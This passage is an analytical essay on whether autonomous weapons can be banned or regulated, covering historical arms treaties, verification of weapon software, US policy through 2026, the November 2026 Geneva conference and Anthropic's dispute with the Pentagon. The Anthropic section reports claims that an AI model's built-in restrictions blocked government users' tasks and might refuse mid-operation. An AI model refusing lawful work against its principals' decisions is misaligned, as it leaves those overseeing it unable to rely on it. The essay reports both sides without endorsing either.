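They explain the difference with an idea from Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining between enemies. A "focal point" is a line so obvious that two sides can settle on it without talking. "No gas" is one, because any use of gas crosses it. A rule that allows bombing a factory but not the houses around it is a matter of degree, and a lost crew can break it without knowing. Leaders could also keep gas in central stores, but they had to leave bombs with the crews. Front-line units would hold small autonomous drones, so in this respect the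 drones are more like bombs than gas.

The interwar submarine rules failed because they were impractical to follow. The 1930 London Naval Treaty and a 1936 protocol required a submarine to warn a merchant ship before attacking it and to see the crew to safety. Submarines were extremely useful, and sinkings made breaches easy to see. But a submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its only protection, and it had no room for another ship's crew. Britain armed its merchant ships, as it had in the previous war, and even an unarmed ship could radio the submarine's position to the navy. On 3 September 1939, Hitler ordered his submarines to obey the rules. He loosened them within weeks, and eventually all sides sank merchant ships without warning. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

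The submarine rules may be the most worrying precedent for a rule that a person must approve every attack. They required commanders to give up the stealth that made submarines useful, and the enemy's countermeasures made obeying them even more dangerous. Jamming would put similar pressure on a state whose drones must wait for an operator's approval. A government could sign such a rule in good faith and find, two months into a war, that following it means losing most of its drones.

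### Bans on whole classes of weapon

Later treaties tried to remove weapons from arsenals. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. It had no inspectors, and a state that suspected a breach could only complain to the UN Security Council. The Soviet Union was building its second-generation biological weapons programme when it joined, and the work continued in secret into the 1990s. Biological weapons are hard to use in battle because disease can spread to the attacker's own side, but at least one government still put enormous effort into them. Scharre and Lamberth rate the treaty as generally successful, with exceptions. That is a fair assessment of how well it kept biological weapons off the battlefield, but it overstates how well the treaty stopped states from preparing to use them.

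In 1995, members of the CCW banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Many armed forces could build such a laser, and it would have some military value. Yet *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (Crootof, 2015) reports that no state had ever used one in armed conflict. The treaty has no inspectors, though blinded soldiers would be hard to hide. It lets armies keep "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily, and aiming lasers that may blind someone by accident.

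The CCW's 1980 rules on anti-personnel mines were much less successful. They restricted mines near towns and required warning signs or fences in some cases. Many armies ignored the rules, and by the mid-1990s more than 110 million mines lay in 68 countries. Only 14 states supported a ban at the CCW's 1995 conference. Canada therefore moved the negotiations outside the CCW, where no single state could block them, and 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997.

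The Mine Ban Treaty forbids its members to use, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, which have clear military value. It has no regular inspections, but members report on their stocks, and campaigners publish the Landmine Monitor, which collects evidence of breaches. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) calls this the treaty's de facto verification mechanism. States have removed or destroyed more than 53 million mines since 1997. The United States, China and Russia never joined, and Russian forces have laid at least seven types of anti-personnel mine in Ukraine.

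Cluster munitions scatter small bomblets over a wide area. In many common models, 5% to 15% or more of the bomblets fail to explode, and these can kill people years later. A 2008 convention banned the weapons, and monitors have not confirmed any use by its members since then, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026). *Revela informe que las muertes por bombas de racimo se triplicaron* (2026), an article in the Mexican newspaper Vanguardia, reports that 42 members have destroyed all their declared stocks, 1.49 million munitions in total.

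States outside the convention have kept using cluster munitions, including Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Reuters' *Cluster bomb casualties near record, driven by war in Ukraine* (2026) reports that the weapons killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, the third-highest annual toll on record. Monitors also heard allegations against Israel and the United States that they could not verify, according to a researcher quoted in The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026). Cluster munitions leave unexploded bomblets, which are about as much evidence as a weapon can leave. If monitors still struggle to confirm their use, they will find it much harder to establish whether a drone was in autonomous mode when it struck.

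### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty when its withdrawal took effect in March 2025. It cited changed conditions and defence needs, according to *Литва выходит из Конвенции по кассетным боеприпасам*, in which the Belarusian broadcaster СТВ summarises a report by the Russian state news agency TASS.

The mine treaty then lost five members, all of which border Russia, within a few months. UNN's *Finland officially withdrew from the Ottawa Convention* (2026) reports that Lithuania completed its withdrawal on 27 December 2025 and plans to spend hundreds of millions of euros on buying and making munitions. Finland followed on 10 January 2026, six months after notifying the UN, and cited the deteriorating security situation. Its president, Alexander Stubb, said that it would stockpile mines but not use them in peacetime, according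 to Fakti.bg's *Finland withdraws from Ottawa Mine Ban Convention*. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) records that Poland's exit took effect on 20 February 2026, by which time Estonia and Latvia had also left.

Ukraine's position is less clear. President Zelenskyy signed a law on 15 July 2025 that *Finland finally withdraws from the convention banning anti-personnel mines* (2026) describes as a withdrawal. According to Global Rift, Ukraine says it has "suspended" the treaty for the duration of the war, but Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty doesn't allow this. Ukraine's foreign ministry argued that the treaty limits the country's right to defend itself, and that there was no Russian aggression when Ukraine joined. Zelenskyy pointed out that Russia had never joined it.

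These exits are good evidence for the sceptics, because mines are useful and the states that felt most threatened left the treaty as the threat grew. The five countries are only about 3% of the treaty's membership, but most of the others face no comparable threat of invasion, so their staying is only weak evidence against the sceptics. Mines and explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020, and Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links that toll to new use, production and acquisition of mines.

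But the withdrawals were also slow and open. In 2014, the year Russia annexed Crimea, Finland and Ukraine suggested they might leave, but they stayed for more than a decade. A state that gives six months' notice gives its rivals time to respond, unlike one that cheats in secret. Above all, Russia had never joined, so its neighbours were giving up a weapon that their most likely enemy kept. Their withdrawals are therefore weak evidence of how a ban would fare if it bound both sides, but they do suggest what might happen to an autonomous weapons treaty without Russia, China or the United States.

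### Why some agreements hold

Scharre and Lamberth explain this record by whether states want a ban and whether they could keep it. States want one when a weapon seems more horrible than useful. Nuclear weapons cause more suffering than gas by any measure, but they are so powerful that the states that have them won't give them up. Popes banned the use of crossbows against Christians in 1097 and 1139, but crossbows were in widespread use by the end of the twelfth century. Japan, by contrast, virtually abandoned guns for 250 years, largely because it had no serious enemy at home or abroad to use them against.

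Whether states can keep to a ban depends on how clearly it defines what is prohibited, whether armies can obey it in practice, how easily cheating can be detected and how many states must comply. Whether the ban is legally binding matters less. The United States and the Soviet Union held back from a race in anti-satellite weapons without any agreement, while states have broken binding treaties in wartime. Fear that the enemy will respond in kind seems to restrain states more than legal obligation does.

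The Cold War treaties limiting missile defences (1972) and banning intermediate-range missiles (1987) could have intricate rules partly because only two powers had to agree on them. The United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002 because of North Korea and Iran. It left the intermediate-range missile treaty in 2019 after years of Russian violations, and both powers were also worried about China. New START, which capped American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). An earlier treaty limiting warships, agreed by five naval powers in 1922, lasted 14 years before Japan let it lapse.

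Complete bans have generally worked better in war than rules about how to use a weapon. The mine and cluster munitions treaties are worded as complete bans that apply "never under any circumstances", but their definitions contain exceptions that states required before they would sign. The mine treaty doesn't cover anti-vehicle mines, for example, and Australia made sure that the cluster munitions treaty let it keep an artillery shell that releases two anti-tank submunitions.

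This account fits the cases well, but Scharre and Lamberth built it from those same cases, so the fit doesn't test it. The cases are also few and unlike one another. A rule about bullets among European empires may be a poor guide to software that dozens of countries can write. Analysts also have to decide which bans count as successes. Scharre and Lamberth include the ban on weapons on the moon, but hardly anyone had a use for weapons there, so their absence doesn't show that the ban worked. There is even less evidence on inspection. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts only two major arms control agreements since 1945, outside the nuclear field, that have required verification: the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that has since collapsed. This record is too limited to yield a probability that a new ban would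 succeed, but it helps show where one would be weak.

### The dispute over blinding lasers

Campaigners' favourite precedent is the CCW's ban on blinding lasers, which was adopted before anyone had used them in war and has held. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a memorandum to CCW delegates written with a Harvard Law School clinic, presents it as a model for a ban on "killer robots". The memorandum argues that fully autonomous weapons didn't exist yet but were years rather than decades away, so states still had time to act.

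Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, thinks autonomous weapons are a poor match for blinding lasers and much closer to crossbows and submarines. She combined her own study of past bans with a similar one by Sean Watts to list twelve conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed. Only one, public activism, clearly favours a ban on autonomous weapons. When states banned blinding lasers, they knew exactly what they were giving up and had dazzlers to do much the same job. She argues that autonomous weapons are already in use and are uniquely effective where people can't survive or can't react fast enough. They don't necessarily cause unusual injuries, and nobody agrees on which weapons a ban would cover.

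The memorandum acknowledges that blinding lasers would not have transformed war and that autonomous weapons might. By Crootof's account, it concludes that this makes an early ban more urgent. But even if a ban is more urgent, states may not accept it. Even Sauer, who supports a ban, concedes that autonomous weapons matter more militarily than blinding lasers and that commercial interest in the technology is enormous.

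Some lawyers dislike the ban on blinding lasers. Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* points out that international law forbids a laser designed to blind a soldier but allows one that burns him to death. Just Security also published the argument that bans on particular technologies become outdated, because treatments for blindness are improving. The complaint about consistency is reasonable, but it doesn't much weaken the precedent, since armies have obeyed the rule whether or not it makes sense.

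Crootof's objections are strongest against a ban on all autonomous weapons. A ban on those that seek out people would be more like the laser ban, since armies could keep their missile defences and could often use a remotely piloted drone instead. She prefers regulation, ideally through a framework treaty with separate protocols. But rules that allowed bombers, submarines and mines in some circumstances and not others failed in war, which counts against her approach. A narrow but complete ban may be more likely to succeed than either a broad ban or a detailed code of conduct.

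### How autonomous weapons score

The table applies Scharre and Lamberth's factors to a ban on all autonomous weapons and to a ban only on those that attack people. The scores are judgements, explained below.

| Factor | All autonomous weapons | Only those that attack people |
|---|---|---|
| How much states want the weapon | Against a ban | Mixed |
| How horrible it seems | Mixed | For a ban |
| How clear the line is | Against a ban | Mixed |
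| Whether armies can obey in war | Against a ban | Mixed |
| How visible cheating is | Against a ban | Against a ban |
| How many states must comply | Against a ban | Against a ban |

No navy will give up a gun that stops missiles faster than its crew can. Autonomous weapons that target soldiers are easier to replace with remotely controlled ones as long as radio links work, but jamming makes the autonomous weapons more attractive and a rule requiring human approval harder to obey.

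An autonomous drone wounds people in the same way as any other drone, so the horror comes from the idea of a machine choosing whom to kill. That horror is strongest when the target is a person and hardly arises when the target is a missile. Scharre and Lamberth note that people did not fully grasp the horror of gas until armies used it, so opinion could harden against autonomous weapons later, but by then armies might depend on them.

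Scharre and Lamberth think that "no AI" could never be as clear a rule as "no gas", because so many ordinary military tools use AI. "No machine may select a person as a target" is clearer, but it leaves awkward cases, such as a weapon that attacks trucks and kills the drivers. Both bans face the problem that many states could build the weapons, since much of the technology is commercial and widely available. Fear of retaliation might help the narrower ban, because an army that releases person-hunting drones can expect its enemies to do the same.

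Violations of either version would be hard to detect. As the repeated game showed, poor detection matters less when there is little to gain by cheating, which is another argument for a narrow ban.

### Why software is hard to inspect

Arms inspectors have traditionally measured physical things. Fujimoto and Benz describe how the 1987 missile treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart with equipment that measured neutrons from their warheads. No comparable instrument can show what an AI system will do, and research into the inner workings of neural networks hasn't yet produced evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

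Gubrud and Altmann explain why a state could quickly break a treaty that permits "semi-autonomous" weapons. Suppose a drone can already find targets, track them, rank them and steer itself to the one an operator approves. It differs from an autonomous weapon only in waiting for that approval, and a small software change would remove the wait. A state could make that change across its whole fleet as soon as the inspectors left. Cheating on a missile treaty takes far longer because the state has to build missiles.

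Testing may not expose a state that cheats on a ban on autonomous weapons. Gubrud and Altmann hope it would, because an effective autonomous force needs large trials that are difficult to conceal. But a state could hold the same trials openly, with an operator pressing "go" each time, and learn most of what it needed.

Another approach is to limit something that inspectors can see. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states worried about swarms of small drones that kill people could ban all small armed drones, whatever their software. Several Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile instead of checking which ones carried nuclear warheads. Gubrud and Altmann likewise say that a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be easy to verify. But armies would also lose their remotely piloted drones, and few that rely on them would agree to a ban.

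States could instead set rules for behaviour, such as how close an autonomous ship may come to another vessel. Other navies could watch for breaches, although a software update could change the ship's behaviour overnight. States could also control specialised computer chips, but this would work only if the banned weapon can't function without them.

### Records of human decisions

Gubrud and Altmann propose a more detailed version of the "glass box", a recorder for checking attacks afterwards that Altmann later described with Sauer. The operator's console would record what was on the screen, the commands, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. It would also record codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. These codes might be held in physical keys that the weapon would need in order to work.

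When an operator ordered an attack, a glass box on the console would store the time and a hash of the record. The console would send that hash to a second box on the weapon, which would separately log when the weapon fired. The order should come before the shot, and the weapon's box should contain the matching hash. If a weapon fired on its own, its box would show a shot without an order. An international organisation would collect the hashes during inspections, without learning anything about tactics from them.

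The proposal would exempt some defences against missiles and shells. For other attacks, the commander would have to hold fire unless they could tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment.

In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge some of the limits of verification. They call it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon has no hidden autonomous mode, and difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. They think their measures would be enough for weapons that attack people and ordinary military targets, but that weapons of strategic importance might need stronger ones. They rely on combining the records with routine inspections and national intelligence, which they expect to make cheating not worth the risk.

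A hash proves only that nobody changed a record after the box sealed it. It doesn't prove that the record was accurate to begin with, or show how much thought the operator gave to an approval. A drone that explodes on its target also destroys its own box, leaving only the console's half of the evidence. Jamming could cut the link after the order arrives but before the hash does, which would make a lawful attack look like a breach.

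The scheme is therefore probably better at showing that an honest state has complied than at catching a cheat, because a cheat could leave the boxes off. Gubrud and Altmann list the ability to refute false accusations as one of its benefits. This could be the main benefit in an assurance game, where each side arms only because it fears the other will.

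## What governments have done since 2012

If a government were automating its weapons only because it feared a rival, it would loosen its rules when the rival moved ahead, and not just when a new president took office. It would also be willing to accept a limit that bound the rival too, because it would prefer to keep people involved in decisions to use force if it safely could. The American record is the best place to test this, because the United States has published unusually detailed rules for autonomous weapons.

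### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon first set out its policy on autonomy in weapons in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023) requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase does not specify how much judgement is appropriate or when someone has to exercise it. A commander who decides where and when to release a weapon might satisfy the requirement without approving any particular attack.

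People on both sides of the debate misread this policy. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the 2023 revision, points out that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human "in the loop", a phrase that never appeared in the policy. The revision didn't change the basic approach, and an official quoted by the Department of Defense called it "a clarification, not a major change".

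The directive does require a good deal of realistic testing, including against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for more input. A drone sent to look for radars in one valley for half an hour, for example, shouldn't start searching the next valley because the first was empty. Operators need controls that make clear which actions are theirs and which are the machine's, and a clear procedure for switching functions off.

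Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before troops receive them. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The head of research joins them for the first review and the head of acquisition for the second. If engineers modify a semi-autonomous drone to choose its own targets, it counts as a new autonomous weapon and needs both reviews. Gubrud and Altmann worried that a state could make that change across a whole fleet once foreign inspectors had left. The directive forbids American commanders to do this without approval, but it is internal policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite.

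Some weapons are exempt from senior review. The most important exemption covers supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships and crewed vehicles against very fast or very large attacks. A second covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. The directive is therefore most permissive where the argument from speed is strongest. Both exemptions apply only to weapons used against equipment ("materiel"), so the need to stop fast missiles doesn't exempt weapons that target soldiers.

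The Pentagon can also waive the directive's requirements. According to a summary in the AGORA database of AI policy, Congress has since passed a law requiring the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any waiver and give the reason, the weapon concerned and the expected duration.

American policy changed little between 2012 and 2023, while armed drones spread to many more countries. The Pentagon's 2012 directive did not ban any class of weapon, so officials could have responded to a great deal of competitive pressure without rewriting it. The lack of change therefore does not show that the pressure was small.

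### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its doctrine on joint targeting, the procedure by which the American armed forces decide what to attack. The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon hasn't released it. Bloomberg obtained a copy and reported on it that June. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the chapter, the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

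This is a very clear official statement of the claim about competition, although the word "may" makes it a forecast rather than a decision. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and an appendix cautions that automation doesn't replace human thinking. A Joint Staff spokesperson attributed the changes to a multi-year process that drew on exercises, war games and an assessment of future threats.

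The Pentagon replied to Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own. This reply doesn't strictly contradict the chapter, because it describes current practice and the chapter is about the future. But the Pentagon is promising more than the directive requires. Its reply is also hard to reconcile with automatic missile defences, unless it doesn't count their software as AI or their shots as critical decisions.

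The doctrine covers planned attacks as well as sudden ones, so it extends the argument from speed well beyond missile defence. The doctrine also predicts that AI will shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it, which could strengthen that argument. A minute for human approval hardly matters in a process that takes four hours, but if software cuts the rest of the process to ten minutes, the same minute adds 10%. As a military automates everything except approval, approval takes up a growing share of the time, even if no rival has done anything.

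### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews of the directive after that. The update must fit the memorandum's broader policy of adopting AI faster, removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and ensuring that systems are reliable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Having a person on the loop could meet that definition, which doesn't require anyone to approve an attack in advance.

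The memorandum justifies moving faster by saying that earlier American administrations imposed "undue bureaucracy" and that competitors kept deploying autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". The second claim puts Kendall's worry about careless adversaries into a presidential order. The memorandum doesn't name these competitors or describe any of their weapons, and its complaint about bureaucracy would apply even if there were no competitors.

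The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, responded to the memorandum with *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego argued that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an ally might respond by closing its bases or airspace to American forces (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). An enemy who understood this could trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident.

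Gallego asked six questions and set a deadline of 26 June. They covered friendly fire, enemy manipulation and harm to civilians in host countries. He also asked whether allies had been briefed about autonomous weapons on their territory. His argument gives a self-interested reason for caution, because in the earlier game, a weapon that an enemy can turn against its owner's alliances lowers the payoff from arming alone. But he was objecting to an update that nobody had yet written, and the memorandum does call for rigorous testing.

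The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September. As of early December 2026, the 2023 directive appears to be the latest public version, so outsiders can't tell whether the Pentagon has loosened the senior review or changed the wording on human judgement. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished the update without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

The evidence is better on how the Pentagon applies its existing guidance. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on a survey of ten officials, each involved in building a different AI weapon or tool. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three didn't know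 whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. The office that teaches these principles had filled only three of its ten approved posts by February.

Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The principles also come from a 2021 memo that is separate from the directive. Still, the officials said they needed more access to expertise. Safeguards can weaken for lack of staff to apply them, which has little to do with what China or Russia is building.

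### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September, Hegseth proposed a headquarters for drones and other uncrewed weapons, to be led by a four-star officer. It would be the American military's 12th combatant command, according to Peniston's *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (2026). Combatant commands direct forces from several services, either in one region or for one kind of task.

Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon plans to choose a commander for the proposed command by 7 January 2027 and wants it to begin operating by 1 October 2027. She writes that the command needs authorisation from Congress, but National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* argues that the president can create it under existing law if he notifies Congress, and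 that only the special budget and purchasing powers may need legislation. The Senate would have to confirm the commander either way.

The name is a little misleading, because much of the plan concerns buying large numbers of cheap uncrewed weapons, which may or may not choose their own targets. A Pentagon memo of 30 November describes the mission as building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more to stop a drone than the drone costs. Hegseth compared the drones to the English longbows that beat a larger and better-armoured French army at Agincourt in 1415. This is an argument about competition, but it depends on price and numbers and does not depend on whether a person has to approve each attack. A force of ten thousand remotely piloted drones would fit it, if the Pentagon could find enough pilots and keep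 the radio links working.

One defence secretary's enthusiasm can't easily explain all this, because pressure for the change also comes from outside the administration. A Senate committee's defence bill would authorise a similar command for robotic and autonomous systems, according to National Law Review, though it is unclear whether the final law will include it. The Army has also ordered its own reorganisation and wants autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and other systems by the 2028 fiscal year.

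A memo that Hegseth signed two days earlier uses the argument from speed in another way. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order to approve defences against drones more quickly. Lawyers should complete their weapon reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need, and commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. The memo leaves the rules for using these defences unchanged. The delays it tries to remove last weeks or months and occur in offices, so a government could remove all of them and still require a person to approve every shot.

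### Other governments

China, Russia, Israel, Britain and Ukraine have disclosed more about their principles than about how their weapons work. In 2018 China told the CCW that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It proposed a very narrow definition, which covered only weapons that, among other things, nobody could stop once they had started and that would keep learning in ways people didn't expect. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so China would give up little by banning it. The ban wouldn't cover a drone that picks out vehicles by itself but that its crew can recall.

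Russia has long argued that the existing law of war is sufficient. Israel has also resisted a new treaty, arguing in part that autonomous weapons could sometimes spare civilians. Britain's 2022 policy on military AI calls for human involvement suited to the context, which could mean live supervision or limits that people set in advance. This is close to the American formula of "appropriate levels" of judgement and has the same weakness, because a government can decide after the fact what the context allowed.

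Ukraine has the most obvious reason to respond to a rival, since Russia invaded it. In 2024 Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for uncrewed systems. A former Ukrainian defence minister has launched an "Army of Robots" initiative, according to a headline alongside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). A former minister's project isn't government policy, however.

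The Chinese, British and American positions all leave room for a weapon to choose its own target in some circumstances. This could reflect rivalry, with each government refusing to give up weapons the others might keep, or it could equally be because all three expect such weapons to be useful.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Before the CCW's review conference in November 2026, the treaty's expert group agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be legally binding (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). Human Rights Watch and its allies wanted the conference to turn these elements into a mandate to negotiate a new protocol within one year.

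Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reported that most countries at the conference supported binding rules, while the United States and Russia opposed them. Some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop". Because the CCW works by consensus, the majority couldn't outvote the objectors.

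The conference ended early on 21 November with a two-year mandate for the expert group to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. A binding protocol is one option. The decision creates no new restrictions in the meantime.

*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, and the conference's Swiss president both called the result a "significant achievement". Nakamitsu said a binding instrument was still possible, although the UN secretary-general had wanted governments to finish one by the end of 2026. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called the mandate "watered-down". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. A committee of the UN General Assembly had approved a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument the month before, and the ICRC urged governments to act on it.

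These 163 states are about 84% of the UN's 193 members. The vote shows that demand for negotiations extends far beyond campaign groups. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen to the weapons, because most of those states have little prospect of building advanced ones, and a vote to negotiate doesn't commit anyone to accept the result. The states that want a treaty could negotiate it outside the CCW, as happened with the mine treaty, so that the United States and Russia would have no veto. Those two countries would then probably stay out, and the withdrawals from the mine treaty exposed the same weakness.

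American and Russian opposition is hard to reconcile with the view that rivalry forces reluctant states to arm. Two states in a prisoner's dilemma should welcome a treaty that restrains both, but the United States and Russia have opposed even a promise to negotiate binding rules. They may believe that nobody could verify such a treaty, and with good reason, because software is difficult to inspect. The United States may also worry more about China than about Russia. But both governments may simply want the weapons, in which case they aren't in a prisoner's dilemma. If verification were the only obstacle, they could have accepted negotiations and made inspection a condition for signing.

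### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies that supply AI to armed forces can also refuse some uses of it. Anthropic, an American AI company, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. That September the Pentagon insisted that Anthropic's model, Claude, be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

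Talks failed. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Trump and Hegseth responded in late February and early March 2026 by designating the company a risk to the national security supply chain, telling all federal agencies to stop using its products and banning defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

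Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's AI isn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that the military, not a private company, makes operational decisions, and described the two exceptions as limits on broad areas of use. The Pentagon objected to a supplier having any such control. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that Todd Blanche, acting for the government, argued that operational control belongs to the president and the military, "not a tech company". The Pentagon also said that it didn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The immediate dispute was therefore over who decides how Claude can be used, not over a particular weapon that the Pentagon wanted to build with it.

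The Pentagon also had a practical worry that a model trained to refuse certain tasks might refuse in the middle of an operation, perhaps because it had misjudged what it was being asked to do. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a vendor creates this uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical product. Anthropic's concern about reliability is that a weapon might attack when it shouldn't. Both concerns are reasonable, and evidence for one doesn't refute the other.

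Two courts reached different results, partly because Hegseth relied on two different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation along with the wider bans, and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. She wrote that officials wanted to make a "public example" of the company, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports.

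On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* sets out the reasoning. The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had already blocked some tasks that government users requested, and thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system might "fail to engage". It found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the law against threats such as foreign sabotage, and that the ruling would let a defence secretary officially designate any contractor a security threat for refusing his demands.

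The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the wider bans no longer apply. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) judged in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in the government's favour before.

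Anthropic has maintained its restraint so far, but the company puts the cost at billions of dollars in lost business, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It is unclear whether this restraint has kept any weapon from being built. NSPM-11 directs the Pentagon to use advanced models from several vendors so that it doesn't depend on one. It also orders agencies to make sure that no company can block or disable an AI system that the military relies on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, unless officials grant a waiver. Other suppliers that follow Anthropic's example could therefore lose government business too.

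The companies face a similar problem to states. If every leading supplier refused the same use, the Pentagon would have to accept the limit or build its own model, but each supplier can win contracts by agreeing when the others refuse. The dispute with Anthropic is still a poor test of whether foreign competition makes restraint impossible, because the pressure came from Anthropic's customer, and the Pentagon could have accepted a limit on uses it said it wasn't planning.

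### Reasons on paper

A government has several motives for citing its rivals, whether or not it fears them. A foreign threat helps to win money from a legislature and makes a safety review look like help for the enemy. An official who already wanted to abolish that review can give competition as the reason. NSPM-11 might be an example, since it blames domestic predecessors and foreign competitors in the same paragraph. It might also be sincere, since the text would probably read the same either way.

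Secrecy makes it even harder to tell whether governments are responding to rivals. The public learned of the targeting doctrine from a journalist, and NSPM-11 provides for a classified annex. If American officials have detailed intelligence about a rival's autonomous weapons, it is more likely to be in the annex than in a public memorandum. A government that is responding to a rival may also prefer not to admit it.

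Either a change of government or competition with rival armies could explain the timing of the American changes. The previous update of the targeting doctrine dates from September 2024, before Trump returned to office, and the new version came out fifteen months after his return. Rival armies were improving their drones throughout that period. Separating the two explanations would require knowing what the same officials would have done if their rivals had held back, and no official document records that.

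## War games and survey experiments on responses to a rival's machines

In a war game, players take charge of one side in an imagined crisis and decide what to do. Researchers can run the same crisis twice and change one thing, such as what the players know about the enemy's weapons. A survey experiment does the same with a few paragraphs of text and many more people. Researchers can therefore use both methods to study what the same people would do if their rival held back, a question that official documents leave open.

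A drawback of war games is that players have nothing at stake. They don't risk losing a child or an election, and they know the crisis will soon be over. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, also warn that games give players a strong and unrealistic bias toward action. Players who have set aside a day for a simulated war over Taiwan, for example, may find it dull to wait and see.

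### A crisis at machine speed

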